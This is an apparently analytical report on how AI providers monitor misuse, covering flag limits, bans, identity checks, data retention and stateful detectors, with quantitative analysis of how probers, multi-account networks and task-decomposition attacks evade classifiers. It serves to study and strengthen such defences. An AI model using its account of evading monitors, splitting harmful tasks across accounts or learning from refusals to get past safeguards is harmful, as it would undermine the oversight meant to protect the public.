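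A bound of 114 bits is far too loose to be useful against a user who wants one harmful request to pass, and the number of flags matters more. If the user sends only requests that would count as a success if they passed, every answer before the first success is a flag. Those answers are all the same, so the user could have written the whole list of requests beforehand. If no request on the list has more than a one in 1,000 chance of passing, ten tries succeed at most 1% of the time. Without the limit, 10,000 independent tries, each with a one in 1,000 chance, would almost certainly produce a success.

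To improve on 1%, a user has to mix in harmless inputs and learn from which of them pass. The limit gives no useful guarantee against this. It also helps little against blind tries if the monitor misses too many harmful inputs. If each try has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten tries will pass about 40% of the time.

### False flags on honest accounts

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an account that sends 10,000 harmless queries gets ten false flags on average. If the flags occur independently and the company closes accounts that reach ten flags, this account has a 54% chance of being closed.

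Some published rates for deployed monitors are above this figure and others are below it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may answer. The published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation refused 0.38% of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for four later versions. The table applies each rate to an account that sends 10,000 requests and is closed at ten flags.

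| System | Share of traffic refused | Expected flags | Chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as reported in 2025 | 0.38% | 38 | almost 100% |
| Separate input and output classifiers, retested | 0.073% | 7.3 | 20% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 3.8 | 0.6% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 3.6 | 0.4% |
| Final version with an internal probe | 0.050% | 5 | 3% |

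An account is closed only after ten flags, so a small difference in the flag rate greatly changes how many accounts are closed. The final version refuses about 40% more traffic than the two-stage version but would close about eight times as many of these accounts.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper is the share of all traffic that the system would have refused. Some of those requests may have been real misuse, so the false positive rate could be lower. The figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking any of it. In normal use, people may retry a refused request and be flagged again.

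The final version first screens all traffic with a probe that takes little compute. The probe reads the model's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of requests to a stronger classifier. A flag limit would have to count only the final verdicts. If it counted every request the probe passed on, an honest account would reach ten flags after fewer than 200 requests.

Some users also get far more false flags than the average, and others far fewer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with did. If a monitor flags 1% of a biologist's requests, the account reaches ten flags after about 1,000 requests, while someone who only asks for recipes may never get one. A limit that also covered cybersecurity and other topics would have to allow for false flags from the classifiers for those topics.

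### Human review, expiry and higher limits

Human review can prevent most false bans. If reviewers clear nine out of ten false flags, the account's expected number of false flags falls from ten to one, and its chance of reaching the limit falls from 54% to about one in nine million. The company can save work by reviewing an account only when it reaches the limit. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts each send 10,000 requests, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of those requests. Reviewers would have to read about 5,000 flags to check every one, but only about 32 accounts would reach ten flags, so they would read about 320 instead.

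Review is less useful for limiting leakage. A reviewer decides whether a request was misuse, but a prober can learn just as much from a flag on a harmless request. If cleared flags no longer count towards the limit, a user who probes with harmless inputs can continue indefinitely. The company could keep a second count that includes cleared flags and use it to decide which accounts to examine for signs of probing.

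Flags also have to expire, or every busy account would eventually close. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest account would collect ten flags after about 20,000 requests on average. If the count resets every month, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month has almost no chance of reaching ten. But a patient prober can collect nine flags a month, or 108 a year, without losing the account. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 108 blind tries succeeds.

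A monthly count doesn't protect the heaviest honest users enough. An account that sends 10,000 requests every month would still have about a 32% chance of closure within a year. The company could instead raise the limit with traffic, for example by allowing one flag for every 500 requests. The same account would then almost never reach the limit. A prober could raise their own limit by sending harmless requests, but would have to pay for 500 requests for each additional flag allowed.

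Verified users could have a higher limit because the company knows who they are and has some idea of what they do. But with a limit of 100 flags, 10,000 answers can leak up to 809 bits, so a stolen verified account would be more useful to a prober than an ordinary one. Even that limit would be too low for the biologist, who expects 100 false flags in 10,000 requests. Such users also need a monitor that allows their field of work.

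### Thousands of accounts

A user with m accounts has m times the allowance. One hundred accounts with ten flags each allow 1,000 blind tries, and at a pass rate of one in 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one try passes. The bound on leakage rises to 11,400 bits. The limit is therefore effective only to the extent that the company can stop people from opening new accounts.

Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes networks much larger than this. It attributes one campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. They were collecting Claude's answers to train other models, not studying a misuse monitor, but 5,000 accounts with ten flags each would allow 50,000 blind tries.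 Even if only one try in a million passed, the chance of at least one success would be about 5%.

In another campaign in the report, which was closer to probing, a lab sent more than 12,000 trial requests to test ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful methods in a larger campaign. If 12,000 requests had failed and each failure had counted as a flag, the lab would have needed about 1,200 accounts under a limit of ten flags per account.

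Linking accounts can restore the limit. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in the same proxy network, then tries to attribute them to one organisation so that it can act against all of them. According to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

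Counting flags across linked accounts is fair only if the accounts belong to the same person. Suppose 100 people at a university use the same network, and each sends 1,000 harmless requests. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, they collect about 50 flags in total. If the company treated them as one user with a limit of ten flags, it would almost certainly close all their accounts. Links based on a payment card or identity document are less likely to group strangers than links based on a network address.

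### Identity checks

An identity check ties the allowance to a person or business instead of an email address. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for certain capabilities and for safety or routine integrity reasons. Individuals need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. In its September report, Anthropic says that signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country can lead to a check, and that it bans accounts that fail it.

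Identity checks make a new account cost as much as a usable identity, rather than an email address. They are less effective against stolen access. The proxy networks in Anthropic's report often used the credentials of legitimate companies, whose accounts might already have passed a check. Resellers can also serve many people through one identity. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

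A ban also may not keep an operator out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

The checks also burden honest users, who must trust the company and its contractor with sensitive documents. Anthropic uses the firm Persona to collect and hold the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. Requiring a check only after a few flags would spare most users, but it would let a prober use up those first flags on each new account.

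### Warnings and bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies act on repeated flags, but neither publishes an exact limit. OpenAI began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. As described, this policy limits time rather than the number of flags, so a prober could collect many flags during that period.

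Counting flags per account is harder for apps built on OpenAI's models because thousands of people may share one developer account. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifiers are optional, and a dishonest developer could invent new ones, so OpenAI also holds the organisation responsible for repeated violations. It asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which OpenAI cannot easily do itself. A mistaken block is hard to correct because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

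Delaying the answer while OpenAI runs extra checks is less disruptive than a block, but if the user notices the delay, each query has three possible outcomes and can reveal up to 1.58 bits.

Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations, among other reasons, and first warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much violating activity occurs across the whole account. The company can also put an organisation on hold, and the organisation's members can then request a review.

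According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but reversals made up less than 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure measures the rate of false bans, because many honest users may not bother to appeal and the operators of fake accounts have little reason to. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million bans would have been false, but the true number is probably much lower. The totals also cover every reason for a ban, including use from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about misuse classifiers in particular.

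OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that an organisation that exceeds certain thresholds can lose access to the covered models for seven days, and may appeal to get it back sooner. It also acknowledges that the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work. A temporary suspension harms an honest user less than a permanent ban does. But if the user gets a full allowance of flags after each suspension, a prober can wait and then resume probing.

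### Customers whose data the company does not keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the company deletes their prompts and answers after processing them. A flag limit can still work because a counter does not need to store text. Review is harder because nobody at the company can read a flagged request after it is deleted.

Zero retention can also make verdicts more visible. In its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI applies account thresholds to all organisations, but also returns errors on individual requests from those with zero retention. An organisation whose data OpenAI keeps may learn only that it has crossed a threshold, while one with zero retention can see which requests triggered the monitor. In the example with 10,000 queries and ten flags, this raises the information revealed from about 13 bits to about 114.

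Anthropic restricted zero retention when it released Fable 5. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that from 9 June 2026 it kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system logged every access. Many companies in regulated industries found these terms hard to accept.

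Both developers then looked for ways to monitor data that customers keep themselves. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions, including repeated probing and coordination between accounts. OpenAI's staff decide whether to act based on an alert's category and severity, without seeing the conversation. Customers can investigate the alert in their own records and share the relevant text if they appeal.

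A month later, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go to the customer's staff, who are often the only people with permission to read the material. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. The alerts contain no prompts or responses.

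This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. It works less well if the customer is probing the monitor, because the customer then receives the alerts. The alerts may also reveal more than a refusal does, since they show which patterns of behaviour the monitor detects. The company therefore has to choose these customers carefully. The platform for life scientists that Anthropic banned in May had used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic, and after the ban its users still reached Claude through zero-retention partners.

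## Detecting probing from the pattern of queries

A flag limit counts only the inputs that the monitor flags, but a prober can learn just as much from those that pass. A company can instead examine everything an account sends and look for signs of probing, such as a long run of nearly identical inputs. The answers stay accurate, and honest users notice nothing unless the detector wrongly identifies them as probers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspected that a service may have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction. Detection, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, tries to avoid that loss.

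### Two early detectors

*PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues, examines the distances between a user's queries. The researchers expected the distances between honest queries to roughly follow a bell curve, as distances between random points in a bounded space do. A program that copies a classifier makes many of its queries by changing earlier ones by a fixed step, so some distances occur far too often for a bell curve.

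1. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query with the same label.
2. It stores the new query for later comparisons unless that distance is unusually small.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
4. If the statistic falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

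On a classifier for handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 20 to 30 queries of their first synthetic image, with no false alarms. On a classifier for traffic signs, it missed one attack at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught this attack after 440 queries but raised false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 honest queries. If the blocks are independent, a user who sends 6,000 queries has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. The 0.1% excludes honest queries from a simulated car that photographs each sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those queries set off many alarms.

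Juuti and colleagues estimated that, to avoid detection, a prober who knew the design would need to send at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. The detector therefore slows such a prober by a constant factor, as noise does.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner presented a way to detect people searching for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Such a search sends thousands of variations on one image. Their detector uses a neural network to reduce each query to 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It averages the distances from each query to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account, and raises an alarm if the average is too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images, sent in random order, would trigger an alarm.

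Both attacks the researchers tested always succeeded eventually, but one set off 288 alarms in 14,720 queries and the other 6,377 in 325,200, which is one alarm for every 51 queries in both cases. The detector cannot raise alarms more often, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and can clear the account's history after each alarm. If every alarm closes an account, the attack with fewer queries needs almost 300 accounts. When the researchers disguised the queries to look less alike, the attacks still set off at least 100 alarms on average. Needing that many accounts would deter most individuals, but not the operators of the network of nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic banned.

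Later evaluations were less favourable. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA works well against attacks that create queries by altering earlier ones, but is unsuitable for detecting more general ways of copying a classifier, such as sending it ordinary images from other collections. *MalProtect* (2023) tested similar detectors on malware classifiers. An attack evaded the earlier designs at least 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded the paper's own design at most about 18% of the time.

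*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that these detectors assume the company can link queries to one person who works mostly alone. It also argues that only tests against fully adaptive opponents measure the detectors reliably, and describes an attack that used a detector's own rejections to learn how to avoid it. An alarm the user can see leaks information in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the prober cannot tell exactly which query caused the alarm.

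### Catching probers and accusing honest users

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit for detectors that flag any query too similar to an earlier one. It uses five quantities:

- The detection rate is the chance that the detector flags a randomly altered copy of an earlier query.
- The false positive rate, a, is the chance that two unrelated honest queries are similar enough to set it off.
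- The spread, β, is the typical size of the prober's change to each feature.
- M is the average distance between two honest queries.
- K is the ratio between the most and the least that the detector's measure of similarity stretches distances. It is 1 if the measure stretches all distances equally.

The detection rate is at most the probability that the prober's change is shorter than

K × M/(1 − a).

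A more tolerant detector catches larger changes, but if it treated distances well above M as suspicious, it would accuse many honest users.

The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off but gives few useful numbers. With d features, the prober's change has a typical length of β√d, so the limit is weak until the altered copies are about as far apart as unrelated honest queries. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the distance in the formula by less than 1%.

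A simplified model in the same paper is more informative once its formula is corrected. The model divides the space of inputs into cells of width 1, with each honest query near the centre of its own cell, and flags any query that falls into the same cell as an earlier one. The published formula uses the chance that a change moves every feature out of the cell, although moving one feature out is enough to put the query in a different cell. The corrected formula shows that a small increase in the spread of queries can make a nearly perfect detector useless. With 1,000 features and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the maximum detection rate falls from 99.9% at a spread of 0.1 to 42% at 0.15 and 0.1% at 0.2.

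When Hooda and colleagues tested two image detectors, wider spacing between queries made them harder to detect but gave the prober a poorer estimate of how to change the image.

False alarms are more likely with text because honest queries are often very similar. An app may put every customer's question into the same long template, and people often reword a request that failed. The theorem's false positive rate is for a single pair of queries, but each new query is compared with every stored one. If unrelated queries match once in a million pairs and an account has 10,000 stored queries, about 1% of its new honest queries will match a stored one.

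### Covert learning

A better detector might catch the attacks that these designs missed, but *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that for some functions, no efficient detector can recognise certain queries. In the paper's setting, a learner sends queries to an unknown function while an observer sees every query and answer. The learning is covert if a program given only random inputs and the function's answers to them can produce a record that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. To the observer, the learner then looks like someone who sends random inputs.

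Probing can be detected from the pattern of queries only if the function is hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries. A parity function, for example, outputs whether a secret subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of 1s. A user can find the subset by setting one bit at a time to 1, but these queries are conspicuous. The user can also find it from random inputs by solving linear equations if all the answers are correct, but this stops working if even a small share is wrong. With 10,000 bits and 1% wrong answers, a set of 10,000 equations has about a 2 × 10^-44 chance of containing no errors.

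The assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem is called learning parity with noise (LPN), and cryptographers have also based public-key encryption on it. Canetti and Karchmer use LPN to disguise queries. The learner adds to each useful query a mask made from random inputs and a secret that only the learner knows. Under the LPN assumption, the result looks random to everyone else. For a parity function, the answer to the sum of two inputs is the sum of the answers to each input, so the learner can remove the mask's effect.

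Their results cover three learning problems:

- learning noisy parity functions
- finding the parities of a few bits that best match an arbitrary yes-or-no function
- approximating a function with a decision tree, which reaches its verdict through a series of questions about single bits

In the second problem, the number of bits can grow at most logarithmically with the length of the input, and in the third, the size of the tree can grow at most polynomially. Both results also need the stronger assumption that LPN stays hard even for algorithms that run for much longer than polynomial time.

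Canetti and Karchmer noted that this casts doubt on PRADA and similar detectors. In 2023 Karchmer proved a limit on all "observational" defences, which look for extraction in the distribution of a user's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest users can query freely, and sound if it catches everyone who copies the model. If the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence can be sound and satisfy even a basic form of completeness for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. The attack in the proof fixes all its queries in advance, so a defence could not detect it by checking whether later queries depend on earlier answers.

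### What the theorem means for language classifiers

Neural networks can compute decision trees, so under the same assumption no efficient observational defence works for every neural network. But this result does not provide an attack on any particular trained monitor, and an attack that is efficient in theory may still need an impractical number of queries.

The theorem's ordinary queries also differ from real traffic. In Canetti and Karchmer's results for decision trees, ordinary inputs are strings of random bits, and adding two such strings gives another one. Adding two texts bit by bit gives gibberish, which would stand out immediately. Karchmer extended the method to some inputs whose bits are independent but not evenly balanced, though only for functions that depend on very few bits, and the words in a sentence are not independent. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues,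 2025) extends the framework to quantum data, but nobody seems to have extended it to text.

A misuse prober also has to send text about the harmful subject. If one ordinary request in 10,000 concerns that subject, a prober who keeps to this proportion has to send ten million requests to include 1,000 about it. A larger share would make the account stand out, unless it could pass for a specialist's. An account that asks mainly about viruses is unusual among average users but not among virologists, so whether it stands out depends on which users the company compares it with.

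A prober who imitates ordinary traffic also learns less from each answer. If the monitor flags 1% of the prober's queries, the same rate as for other users, each answer provides at most 0.08 bits on average. Copying the earlier flat boundary of 20,000 bits would then take at least 250,000 answers and cause about 2,500 flags, so a limit on flags per account could stop the copying even if no detector noticed it.

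No one has proved whether covert queries exist for realistic language classifiers, or shown that a detector can reliably catch people who copy such a classifier.

### Linking conversations

Published tests on language models mostly concern a related problem, where someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Like probing, this may be visible only across many requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a detector that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of up to 400, and has a language model judge them together. They measured the probability that the detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users when Llama-3-70B was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the judge was a smaller model trained for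 the task.

Mixing in many harmless queries significantly raised the false positive rate for every classifier tested. Because probers are rare, most alarms would be false, as with flags on single conversations. If one account in 10,000 is probing, and a detector flags 90% of probing accounts and 0.1% of honest ones, only about 8% of the accounts it flags are probing.

Brown and colleagues assume that the company can link all of a person's queries. Without this link, hiding becomes easier in theory too. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) divide a learner's queries among several servers and hide the learning from any group that is missing at least one server. Their method covers functions that combine a small number of parities. A company that examines each account separately is in a similar position to servers that do not share their records.

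*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what language services can detect, without relying on any cryptographic assumption. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers into something harmful. If the company cannot link the accounts, its records are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the requests can tell the two cases apart.

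The paper also calculates how many harmless requests a company must block to stop such attacks. It considers an ideal detector that recognises what every request is for but not who will combine the answers. If other users ask for the same things in the same way, the attack's success rate is at least

1 − β/(d(R − (R − 1)β)),

or zero if this is negative. Here β is the share of these users' requests that the detector blocks, and R is the number of attempts the attacker can make at each step. The quantity d adds up, over all the harmful tasks, the smallest share of harmless requests that match any one step. In one test with 91 tasks, 365 steps and one matching harmless request per step, d is 91/365, or about 0.25. The table applies the formula to this case.

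| Attempts at each step | Attack success if 1% of matching harmless requests are blocked | Attack success if 5% are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Whether the success rate rises with more attempts depends on what the company counts. Honest users also retry after a mistaken block, which adds to the number of blocked requests. If the company instead limits the share of honest tasks that fail on every attempt, the success rate is the same for any number of attempts, at 96% for a limit of 1%.

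The company does better if honest users keep returning under recognisable accounts while attacks come from new ones, because it can treat new accounts more strictly. But an attacker who sees which requests pass can adapt. In experiments, a program that learned only from this feedback succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. The detector cannot learn in the same way, because a block does not reveal whether the user was an attacker.

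Sun and colleagues tested ten detectors. Each one failed to stop the attacks, blocked more than 1% of the matching harmless requests, or blocked more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. They conclude that a company needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or later checks. If the company also delayed acting on its verdicts, the program in the experiment would lose the immediate feedback it learned from.
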